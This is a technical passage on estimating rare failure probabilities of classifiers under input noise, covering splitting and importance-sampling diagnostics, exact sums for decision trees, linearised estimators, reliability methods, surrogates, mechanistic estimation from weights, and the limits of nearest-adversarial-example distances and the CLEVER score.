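The most useful check on splitting is to keep doubling the number of chain steps until the estimate stops changing. If the estimate rises with more steps, it was too low. When chains hardly move, the samples remain near-copies of a few survivors and the next level is barely higher than the last, but the algorithm still multiplies the estimate by 0.1. It therefore needs too many levels to reach failure, or the estimate reaches the floor and the algorithm returns zero. Tit and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST.

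The assessor can also detect stuck chains more directly by recording how often the chains accept a step and how far each sample has travelled from its starting point at the end of a move. A high acceptance rate alone does not rule out stuck chains, because tiny steps are usually accepted. Webb and colleagues adjusted the step size to keep the acceptance rate near 23%. Counting how many of the original draws still have descendants among the samples also helps. If all 10,000 samples descend from one draw after the third level, they may all be moving toward the same failure region.

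Repeated runs from independent random seeds show the true spread of the estimates, which the idealised formula understates. The assessor should average the estimates, not their logarithms. For the last-particle algorithm with N = 2 and a true P of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, averaging logarithms would give about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the spread is wide, most runs fall below the true value and a few land far above it, so a typical single run makes the model look safer than it is.

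The main warning sign in importance sampling is that a few failures supply most of the total weight. The effective sample size measures this, and the assessor should compute it from the failing draws only. Non-failing draws can have very large weights without affecting the estimate, so including them would make a good shift look bad. With the ideal shift in the photograph example, 1,000 draws include about 500 failures, whose effective sample size is around 150. If the effective sample size is only two or three, or the estimate jumps whenever a new failure is drawn, the reported standard error is unreliable. A large effective sample size doesn't rule out a missed region, because the weights contain no information about failures outside the sample.

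Discontinuous margins cause a different problem. A random forest of ten trees with one vote each has only a few possible margins, so many samples tie. If all the survivors have the same margin and only one disturbance in 10,000 reaches the next possible value, the level stays where it is, every sample counts as a survivor, and the estimate is multiplied by 1. The algorithm can repeat this for a long time without reaching the floor. A network can produce similar ties if the assessor computes the margin from its output probabilities, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. Using the logits avoids these ties. If a model returns only a label, there are no intermediate levels, and splitting offers no advantage over plain sampling.

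## Approximating the model so that the probability can be calculated

The stepped margins of tree-based classifiers can stall multilevel splitting, but they also allow the failure probability to be calculated exactly. The curved boundaries of neural networks rule out such a calculation. An assessor can instead replace the network with a simpler approximation whose failure probability is easy to compute. This removes most of the sampling error but introduces an approximation error that, unlike sampling error, repeated runs would not reveal.

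### Exact sums for decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, so all its decision boundaries are parallel to the axes. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, use this to calculate real-world robustness without random draws:

1. Collect the thresholds for each feature from every decision node in the tree.
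2. Cut the input space at every threshold. If feature i has kᵢ thresholds, this gives (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)…(k_d + 1) boxes.
3. Classify one point inside each box. The whole box has the same label.
4. Add up the probabilities that the disturbed input lands in a box with the original label.

If the errors are Gaussian and independent, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per feature:

∏ᵢ [ Φ((uᵢ − xᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((lᵢ − xᵢ)/σᵢ) ],

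where the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ along feature i. Correlated errors require a numerical routine for the multivariate normal distribution.

Suppose a tree predicts fog if the temperature is at most 4 °C and the wind at most 3 m/s. A station records 2 °C and 2 m/s, with standard errors of 1 °C and 0.5 m/s. Both readings are two standard errors below their thresholds, so the prediction stays the same with probability Φ(2)² = 95.5%, and P is 4.5%. When failures are rare, it is safer to add up the probabilities of the boxes with other labels directly, because an error of 10⁻⁶ in the sum over the boxes with the predicted label would be ten times as large as a P of 10⁻⁷.

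For a random forest, the assessor merges the thresholds of all the trees and classifies each box with the whole forest. Averaging the robustness of the individual trees would give the wrong answer, because the trees can change their votes in different parts of the input space. The method also works for boosted trees, and for errors that become jointly Gaussian after transforming each feature separately.

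Schweimer and Scher compared the sums with a million random samples per input. They shrank MNIST digits to between 3 × 3 and 10 × 10 pixels (9 to 100 features) and trained single trees of depth 4 to 6. The results of the two methods differed only from the third decimal place and were almost perfectly correlated. These differences are about what sampling error would produce, because a million draws have a standard error of at most 0.0005 in any number of dimensions. Adding features should therefore not increase them, although Schweimer and Scher suggest that it would. Exact sums are more useful for small probabilities, which this comparison did not test.

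The main limit is the number of boxes. For a forest of five trees with 25 features, adding up the boxes that shared an image's label took between 153 and 927 seconds per image. Schweimer and Scher reduced this to between 1 and 99 seconds by keeping only boxes that overlap a larger box drawn around the region containing 99% of the disturbances. They state that the resulting error is no more than one percentage point, but it is usually far smaller. With four features, the larger box extends 3.6 standard deviations from the input in each direction and excludes at most 0.11% of disturbances. With 25 features, it extends 6.7 and excludes fewer than one in a billion.

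The grid also contains many more boxes than necessary. Each leaf of a tree is already a box, so a single tree of depth 6 needs at most 64 boxes, however many features the input has. Five trees with eight leaves each have at most 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations of leaves, whereas the grid for the five-tree forest had at least 183,000 boxes. But a forest of hundreds of trees has too many combinations to handle, and Schweimer and Scher report that large forests exceed the available storage. They also tried standard numerical integration for distributions without a convenient formula, but the results were unstable.

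### Replacing curved boundaries with flat ones

Many networks are also linear within small regions of the input space, but there are far too many regions to list. Han and colleagues instead treat the boundary between the predicted class and every other class as flat, and calculate the probability of crossing at least one of these boundaries.

Let g_i(x) = z_c(x) − z_i(x) be the lead of the predicted class c over class i. A first-order Taylor expansion around the input gives

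g_i(x + ε) ≈ g_i(x) + ∇g_i(x)·ε.

Class i overtakes c when the right-hand side falls below zero. For Gaussian noise, ∇g_i·ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖∇g_i‖. The distance to the flat boundary, in units of σ, is therefore

a_i = g_i(x) / (σ‖∇g_i(x)‖).

With two classes, the failure probability is Φ(−a), as in the flat-boundary case. With C classes there are C − 1 boundaries, and a disturbance may cross several at once. Adding up their probabilities would count such disturbances more than once. The *Taylor estimator* avoids this with a multivariate normal probability:

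robustness ≈ Pr(Z₁ ≤ a₁, …, Z_{C−1} ≤ a_{C−1}).

Each Z_i is a standard normal variable, and the correlation between Z_i and Z_j is the cosine of the angle between the gradients ∇g_i and ∇g_j. For two boundaries that are each 2σ from the input, P is 4.50% if they are at right angles, as in the fog example, 2.28% if they coincide, and 4.55% if they lie on opposite sides of the input.

This probability has no closed form for more than a few classes, so software usually estimates it by sampling in C − 1 dimensions, or nine for CIFAR-10. This saves computation mainly because the samples do not require running the network, although Han and colleagues attribute the saving to the lower dimension. For rare failures, an assessor can skip the sampling and use bounds instead. The linearised P is at least the largest of the values Φ(−a_i) and at most their sum, which for ten classes is at most nine times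 the largest value.

The formula also works for many kinds of independent non-Gaussian noise, because ∇g_i·ε adds up contributions from thousands of pixels and so is close to Gaussian. It can fail if only a few pixels contribute much to the sum. With uniform noise on eight equally important pixels, the sum can never exceed 4.9 standard deviations. The probability of crossing a boundary at 5σ is therefore zero, but the formula gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

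### Fitting the flat boundary to the noise

The Taylor estimator uses the gradient at the undisturbed input, although in high dimensions nearly all disturbed inputs are far from it. Han and colleagues' second estimator, the *MMSE estimator* (for minimum mean squared error), fits the linear function to the noisy inputs instead. It chooses a constant b and a vector u to minimise

E[(g_i(x + ε) − b − u·ε)²].

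Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[g_i(x + ε)], since the noise has mean zero. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives σ²u = E[g_i(x + ε)ε]. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, shows that this expectation equals σ²E[∇g_i(x + ε)], so u = E[∇g_i(x + ε)]. The best fit therefore uses the average lead and the average gradient over the noise. The assessor estimates both by averaging over a few noisy copies of the input and puts them into the formula for a_i.

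Averaging makes a large difference when the boundary curves slightly in many directions. For example, suppose the lead for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1 is 0.5 + w·ε − 0.005‖ε‖², where w has length 1. The Taylor estimator omits the last term, so it places the boundary at 5σ and gives P = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. But ‖ε‖² is close to 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7 on almost every draw, which lowers the lead by 0.154. The effective distance is therefore about 3.5σ and P is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 900 times the Taylor estimate. The MMSE estimator includes this shift in b.

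For two classes, it is easy to derive how the Taylor error depends on noise and curvature. Suppose that the quadratic term always has the same sign and is at most λ‖ε‖² in size, or about λσ²d in d dimensions. The linear and quadratic models then disagree only when the linearised lead falls in a band of that width next to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation σ‖∇g‖ and multiplying by 0.4, the highest density of a standard normal variable, gives

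error in P ≤ 0.4 · λσd / ‖∇g‖.

The bound increases with the noise and the curvature, and decreases as the gradient gets larger. For the MMSE estimator, the average curvature over all directions cancels, so only differences from that average matter. Han and colleagues give a version for several classes that multiplies such terms and omits a factor of √d. The product cannot be right in general, because a single flat boundary would make it zero even if another boundary were strongly curved. These are also bounds on the absolute error, and a bound of 0.001 is of little use when P is 10⁻⁶.

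### Accuracy, speed and softmax confidence

Han and colleagues tested both estimators on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 10,000 plain samples per image as the reference estimate. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the MMSE estimator was closest to the reference, followed closely by the Taylor estimator. Both were more accurate for weaker noise. The MMSE estimator was accurate over a wider range of noise levels when training penalised large gradients. Han and colleagues attribute this to the smoother boundaries of more robust models.

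They also timed the methods on 50 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.1:

| Method | GPU time, one run at a time | GPU time in batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling, 10,000 draws per image | 20 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Taylor estimator | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| MMSE estimator, 5 noisy copies per image | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |

In batches, plain sampling ran at about 14,000 runs per second, compared with the 420 given earlier for this network. At that rate, the two seconds the MMSE estimator needs would be enough for about 570 plain draws per image, with a standard error of at most 0.02. The estimator is therefore worth using at this noise level only if its error is smaller than that.

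The accuracy tests also used 500 noisy copies for the MMSE estimator instead of five. Judging by the times for fewer copies, 500 would take roughly 20 seconds in batches, not much less than plain sampling takes. Five copies may be enough for moderate probabilities but not for rare failures. On a flat boundary, averaging the lead over N copies gives a_i a standard error of 1/√N, or 0.45 for five copies. If the true a_i is 5, an error of that size changes Φ(−a_i) by a factor of about ten. Drawing the copies in pairs, ε and −ε, removes this error on a flat boundary without extra computation.

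To avoid the multivariate normal calculation, Han and colleagues also tried the approximation 1/(1 + Σ exp(−a_i)), whose simple derivative makes it convenient in training. It agreed well with the full calculation at σ = 0.05, and they recommend it especially for the tails. But for a single boundary at 5σ, it gives a failure probability of 0.7%, about 23,000 times the correct value.

Softmax confidence, the probability that a classifier commonly reports for its prediction, has the same form but uses the raw leads g_i instead of a_i, so it ignores how strong the noise is and how quickly the lead shrinks. Han and colleagues found only a weak relationship between confidence and robustness on ordinary ResNet-18 models, and a moderate one on models trained to be more robust. They also trained a small network to tell the images with the highest scores from those with the lowest. On CIFAR-10, it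 was right 92% of the time when images were scored by MMSE robustness, but only 58% of the time when they were scored by softmax confidence. The test set had only about 50 images, and the result mainly shows that robustness is more closely related to visible features such as contrast than softmax confidence is.

### First-order reliability methods

Structural engineers have long used a similar approximation, but they flatten the boundary at the nearest failure instead of at the input. The *first-order reliability method* (FORM) transforms the random quantities into independent standard normal variables ξ, then finds the *design point*, the failure closest to the origin, which is also the most probable one. If the design point is at distance β from the origin, the estimate is P ≈ Φ(−β).

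Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator for the reliability*, a study of soil slopes, give the usual search. With g as the distance from failure in score, it starts at ξ₀ = 0 and repeats

ξ_{k+1} = [ (∇g·ξ_k − g) / ‖∇g‖² ] ∇g,

evaluating g and its gradient at ξ_k each time. The first step has length g/‖∇g‖, which is the Taylor estimator's distance to the boundary for two classes. Later steps correct the distance if the gradient changes along the way.

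A more accurate distance does not always give a more accurate probability. In the CIFAR-10 example with slight curvature, the nearest failure is about 5σ away, so FORM also underestimates P by a factor of about 900. The curvature has little effect along the path to the nearest failure, but its effects add up over 3,072 directions. Second-order versions include the curvature at the design point, which requires second derivatives. The MMSE estimator captures such curvature with less computation by averaging over noisy inputs, but its fit depends mostly on typical disturbances rather than those that cause rare failures.

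### Surrogates fitted to model runs

If gradients are unavailable or the boundary is strongly curved, the assessor can fit a surrogate to a limited number of model runs and apply plain sampling to it. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews the main choices:

- *Gaussian processes* predict the margin at a new point from the margins at nearby points, and also give a standard error. With m model runs, fitting takes time proportional to m³.
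- *Polynomials* are quick to evaluate but need many coefficients. A full quadratic has 20,301 of them for 200 inputs and 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image.
- *Small neural networks* require fewer assumptions about smoothness, but usually need more training data.

An evenly spread set of model runs wastes most of them, since a surrogate only has to be accurate near the decision boundary. A popular family of methods known as AK-MCS therefore chooses the runs one by one:

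1. Draw a large pool of disturbances without running the model on them.
2. Run the model on a small number of them and fit a Gaussian process to the margins.
3. For every disturbance in the pool, divide the size of the predicted margin by its standard error.
4. Run the model where this ratio is smallest, since the surrogate is least certain there which side of the boundary the disturbance is on. Then refit the surrogate.
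5. Stop when every ratio is above a chosen value, commonly 2, and count the predicted failures in the pool.

When failures are rare, a pool of ordinary draws may contain none, so researchers combine the method with importance sampling or splitting. Even then, if the surrogate has missed a failure region, its predictions there can be wrong while its estimated uncertainty is low.

Engineers developed surrogate methods for simulations that take minutes or hours per run. An image network may take only a millisecond, and its boundary depends on thousands of pixels. The surrogate would have to be much faster than the network and still match it closely near the boundary. Surrogates are more promising when something other than the network is slow, such as a simulator that generates weather or road scenes from a few dozen parameters.

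### A slope with 200 random inputs

Robjanghvad and Youwai tested several surrogates on a simulated soil slope 3 metres high. The soil's cohesion and friction angle vary from place to place, and 100 random numbers describe how each property varies, making 200 inputs. For each set of inputs, a simulation computes the factor of safety F, and the slope fails if F is below 1.

On a weak soil, 113 of 1,000 random slopes failed (11.3%). FORM estimated the failure probability at 10.9% with a linear surrogate for ln F, 10.7% with a Gaussian process and 13.0% with a group of small neural networks. All three estimates were within the confidence interval from plain sampling. The more flexible surrogates were no more accurate because ln F was close to a linear function of the inputs.

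With a stronger soil, only one slope in 1,000 failed. Robjanghvad and Youwai therefore ran 300 more simulations with importance sampling, of which 128 failed. This gave a P of 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 12.0 × 10⁻⁴. The other methods gave a wide range of estimates:

| Method | Simulated slopes used | P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling | 300 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lognormal curve fitted to ordinary samples | 1,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
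| Linear surrogate fitted to ordinary samples | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Linear surrogate, importance samples included | 1,300 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Neural surrogate, importance samples included | 1,300 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The linear surrogate fitted only to ordinary samples overestimated P by a factor of 1.7. This error was on the cautious side, but the method does not guarantee that. Adding samples from the failure region brought both surrogates' estimates to within about 25% of the importance sampling estimate, but slightly below it.

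Four million evaluations of the neural surrogate gave a narrow interval for P, 6.8 to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, but this accounts only for sampling error. Robjanghvad and Youwai calculate that a systematic error of 2% in F, about the surrogate's typical error on new slopes, would change P by a factor of about two. Their simulation also differed from a standard engineering program by about 3% on individual slopes, which could inflate P by up to a factor of two.

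A traditional formula that treats the sliding surface as a circle shows the same sensitivity. Its factors of safety correlated at 0.97 with the simulation's but were about 5% too high on the weakest slopes, and its estimate of P was 8.3 times lower. A surrogate can therefore correlate highly with the model and still estimate a small probability poorly.

This formula was still useful to Robjanghvad and Youwai, who used it to choose the centre for importance sampling. They ran the full simulation on the resulting samples, so they estimated the simulation's failure probability, not the formula's. A rough surrogate can guide sampling on a neural network in the same way, as long as the samples still reach all the important failure regions.

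### Surrogates that err on the safe side

A safety authority may want an estimate of the failure probability that is unlikely to be too low. With a Gaussian process, the assessor can count a disturbance as safe only if its predicted margin is several standard errors from failure. The estimate is conservative if the Gaussian process describes the model well, which is difficult to check. Bousquet cites an industrial example of a related approach that took about 200 model runs for just two inputs.

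The assessor can also shift the surrogate's predictions towards failure. They run the model on n new disturbances and find the largest amount by which the surrogate overestimates a disturbance's distance from failure, compared with the model. Shifting every prediction by this amount makes the surrogate at least as pessimistic as the model on all n disturbances. Bousquet's printed formula subtracts the surrogate's and model's outputs in the wrong order, which would leave an over-optimistic surrogate uncorrected.

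By the same reasoning as for a run without failures, the assessor can be 95% confident that the shifted surrogate is still too optimistic on at most 3/n of all disturbances. The upper bound on P has to include that share, so it can't fall below 3/n, and showing that failures are rare takes a large n. If the model never fails in n plain draws, the assessor gets the same bound without any surrogate.

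Known properties of the model can give firmer bounds, but these bounds become much weaker as the number of inputs grows. If the margin has a known maximum rate of change, each run proves that a small region around it is safe or unsafe. After n runs with d inputs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), so halving it takes twice as many runs with two inputs but 512 times as many with ten. Bousquet describes a test in which the output either always rose or always fell as each input increased. With P = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 200 steps, the gap was 4% of P for two inputs but almost nine times P for four.

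### Calculating the average output from the weights

*Mechanistic estimation* uses a network's weights to work out how a distribution of inputs spreads through its layers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed it partly to estimate the probability of rare but catastrophic behaviour. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights. If the last step of the network outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of failure.

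The algorithm describes the values in each layer by their *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the means and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The assessor chooses the highest order K to track, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution.
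2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix W, update them exactly. For example, a mean vector μ becomes Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, approximate the function by the first terms of a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs, and calculate the cumulants of the result.
4. Repeat for every layer and return the mean of the output.

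For example, if the input to a ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, its average output is τ/√(2π), or about 0.4τ. The outputs of ReLU units are not Gaussian, but each neuron in the next layer adds up many of them, so its input is close to Gaussian if the layer is wide. The higher cumulants correct for the remaining difference.

A short series works well for the covariance between two different neurons, which is small in a wide network, but not for the variance of a single neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore handle powers of the same neuron's output separately. Without this and a related correction, the error stopped falling as the network became wider.

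With both corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width of the network. Running N random samples takes about N·n² operations, since each run multiplies by n × n matrices. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy in only about N·n operations, if N is at least of the order of n². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU showed the same scaling.

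At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor operations take up most of the running time.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events in networks of width 256, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, the relative error was below 30%. Plain sampling would need about six million runs for that accuracy. The method outperformed all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

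### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center conjectures a *matching sampling principle*: every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that, in about the time of N model runs, achieves a mean squared error no larger than that of N random samples. The estimator would receive the network's weights and an explanation of its structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights.

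"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but roughly means that the estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without treating a few inputs as representative. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. If nothing in the network's structure explains those outputs, a mechanistic estimator counts only those 100 inputs and leaves its estimate for the rest unchanged.

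An explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, so ARC measures the estimator's average error over a family of related questions about the network. The principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, because some parts of a network may behave like random numbers, and an estimator can do little more than check those one by one.

When a model has useful structure, exploiting it could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ draws. An estimator that uses the conditions' independence can estimate each probability separately with about a million draws and multiply the results.

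The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of them, including intersections of random half-spaces. The multivariate normal probability in the Taylor estimator is also the probability of an intersection of half-spaces, but their boundaries depend on the model's training.

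### Trained, deep and narrow networks

Training creates dependencies between weights that the theory for random networks does not cover. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. For trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, which may require a record of training. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could find a suitable explanation in about the time it takes to train the network, but nobody has shown this for large networks. Meanwhile, researchers have tried extrapolating from sampled activations in trained transformers.

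Depth is a problem because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest's networks have random weights and 32 layers of 256 neurons, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*. AIcrowd calls the eventual goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard".

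In narrow networks, each neuron adds up fewer values, so its input may be far from Gaussian. Tracking more cumulants can then make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can keep up with sampling on a narrow network as the required accuracy increases.

The algorithm also needs a formula for the input distribution. Gaussian sensor noise around a photograph has one, but field recordings and simulators provide only samples. Wu and colleagues list distributions without a known formula as an open problem, whereas plain sampling can use the samples directly.

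## Using the nearest failure as a stand-in

Many assessors report the distance from the input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, instead of estimating the failure probability. Security researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*, while people who explain automated decisions call it a *counterfactual*, as in "with a slightly higher income, you would have got the loan". Both groups look for the x′ closest to x with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Scher and Trügler wrote their paper partly to dispute using this distance as a general robustness score for single predictions.

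The distance to the nearest failure is an attractive stand-in because a search can find a failure where random draws find none. In the earlier ImageNet example, only one random draw in 3.5 million fails, but an attack can follow the gradient of the margin function towards the boundary. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked three ImageNet networks with runs of 50 to 1,000 gradient steps and found a failure for every photograph they tested.

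### When the distance is enough

In the flat-boundary case, P = Φ(−δ/σ), so P falls as the distance δ grows. Ranking inputs by distance then gives the same order as ranking them by robustness, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction and for every input. An assessor who knows σ can also convert the distance into a probability.

Converting between distance and failure rate by assuming a flat boundary is unreliable on real networks. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when they added noise with σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it about 0.25 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that class found a failure at 0.189, where a flat boundary would imply a rate of 0.9%, nine times the measured rate. An attack allowed to produce any wrong class found a failure at 0.024,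 where a flat boundary would imply that 38% of copies fail.

If Gaussian noise causes frequent failures, typical noisy copies must have failures nearby, whatever the shape of the boundary. For example, if 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of a failure. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to image networks. However, a nearby failure doesn't imply frequent failures, because the failure region can be so narrow that noise almost never lands in it.

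### Boundaries of different shape

Suppose three CIFAR-10 images each have their nearest failure at distance 0.5, and the noise has σ = 0.1. One image's failure boundary is flat. The other two boundaries are parts of spheres of radius 100, one curving around the image and the other curving away from it.

| Boundary | Distance to nearest failure | P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curves around the image | 0.5 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
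| Flat | 0.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Curves away from the image | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The radius is 200 times the distance to the closest failure, so the three boundaries look almost identical near that point. But a noise vector is typically about 5.54 long, and that far to the side, a sphere of radius 100 has curved away from its tangent plane by about 5.54²/(2 × 100) = 0.15, or 1.5σ. The failure probabilities therefore differ by a factor of about nine million.

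The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues on random and worst-case disturbances requires a nearly flat boundary. For a random direction in d dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times the input's distance from the boundary, which is more than 15,000 times for CIFAR-10.

Corners have a similar effect. Scher and Trügler calculate the robustness of a rule that predicts class 1 only if two features both exceed their thresholds, so its boundary is a right angle. If an input inside the corner is 3σ from one face and far from the other, its failure probability P is Φ(−3), or 0.135%. If the second face is also 3σ away, P doubles to 1 − Φ(3)² = 0.270%, although the nearest failure is no closer. With the second face at 4σ, P is only 0.138%, so the second face matters only if it is about as close as the first.

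An input on the other side of the boundary, diagonally opposite the tip of the corner, fails only if both features cross their thresholds. If the tip is 3σ away, P is Φ(−3/√2)² = 0.029%. So even with two features, P can vary ninefold at the same distance. More features allow more faces, and with 100 perpendicular faces at 3σ, P is 12.6%. With 3,072 faces, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, it is 98%.

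### Noise with a preferred direction

Distance can also mislead when the boundary is flat. Suppose two features have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2, and the boundary is 1 unit away. If only the first feature matters for crossing it, the boundary is two standard deviations away and P is 2.3%. If only the second matters, the boundary is five standard deviations away and P is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 80,000 times lower.

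Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before the search fixes this example. If the errors are correlated, the assessor can measure the size of a disturbance ε as √(εᵀΣ⁻¹ε), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. The nearest failure by this measure is the design point of the first-order reliability method.

Scher and Trügler point out that changing the units does not account for the shape of the boundary. They also consider scoring an input by the noise density at its nearest failure, but this score ignores the boundary's shape too. In the corner example, the density is the same whether one face or both faces are 3σ away.

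### Do the two measures rank inputs alike?

Scher and Trügler compared the distance with real-world robustness on their Iris random forest and their Ionosphere network. For Iris, they kept two of the three flower classes and computed the distances with a counterfactual library. That library had trouble converging on Ionosphere, so they used an adversarial attack there. They scaled the distances to between 0 and 1 by dividing each by the largest in the test set, and repeated the comparison at several noise levels.

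The two measures gave partly different rankings of the test points on both datasets. Their correlation varied with the noise level and was highest at a level that depends on the classifier. The actual noise level depends on the application, so an assessor cannot assume the two levels will match.

The changed order is better evidence that distance and robustness disagree than the changing correlation is. Suppose three inputs lie at distances 1, 3 and 5 from a flat boundary. At σ = 1 their robustness is 84.1%, 99.87% and 99.99997%. At σ = 2 it is 69.1%, 93.3% and 99.4%. The linear correlation with distance rises from 0.87 to 0.95, although the order is the same and distance determines robustness exactly in both cases. The correlation changes because robustness levels off near 100% as distance grows, and the noise level determines how many inputs are on the level part of the curve.

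Some of the reordering may also come from measurement error. With 10,000 draws per input, many inputs with a P below 10⁻⁴ get an estimated robustness of exactly 1, so their order is arbitrary. The searches also find the nearest failure only approximately, as Scher and Trügler acknowledge. Repeating the experiment on a linear classifier, where robustness and the distance to the nearest failure both have exact formulas, would show how much reordering these errors cause on their own.

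### The CLEVER score

An attack finds a failure, but it may miss a closer one. The attack distance is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, while a safety argument requires a lower limit. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed estimating this lower limit with a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

Let g(x) be the predicted class's lead over class j. If the length of the gradient of g never exceeds L within a radius R of the input, a disturbance of length r ≤ R can reduce the lead by at most L·r. Class j therefore cannot overtake within a distance of g(x)/L. L is known as the local *Lipschitz constant*, and the algorithm estimates it from random samples:

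1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R = 5 around the input.
2. Compute the length of the gradient of g at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the estimate of L. Extreme-value theory allows only three types of limiting distribution for the maximum of many independent draws, and this is the one with a finite upper end.
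5. Return g(x)/L, or R if that is smaller. For an attack that may aim for any class, repeat the procedure for every wrong class and take the smallest result.

The score takes 512,000 gradient computations per class. The same number of plain model runs would measure a failure probability P of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to within 10%, so when P is moderate, the score takes at least as much computation as measuring P directly.

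Weng and colleagues compared the score with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based search:

| Network | Target class | Average attack distance | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
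| Convolutional network with bounded ReLU, MNIST | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |

A true lower limit cannot exceed the distance to a known failure, but the average score does in the last two rows. The score was too high for up to 4% of individual ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for up to about a quarter with Inception-v3.

The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled maxima well on nearly every image, but a good fit doesn't rule out a small steep region that the samples missed. In 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 lie more than 4.99 from its centre, so the algorithm measures gradients much farther from the centre than the nearby failures that matter most.

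### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple counterexample in which a fragile network first rounds each input pixel to one of 255 levels. The network is just as easy to fool, but its output is now constant between rounding steps, so every sampled gradient is zero. The algorithm therefore treats the output as constant everywhere and returns the highest possible score. Replacing each jump with a continuous ramp causes the same problem if the ramp is so steep and narrow that random points almost never land on it.

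*Gradient masking* is any effect that makes gradients uninformative without removing the failures. It can also happen by accident, as when a sigmoid unit saturates and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Goodfellow's main worry was that the algorithm gives no warning of this, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or its gradients are masked. Goodfellow also argued that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound.

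Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. When computing gradients, such a designer can treat the rounding step's output as equal to its input. The team tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer DenseNet. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarse rounding of the pixels and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look more robust. The team also derived a second-order score that uses curvature, and its averages were close to those of the original.

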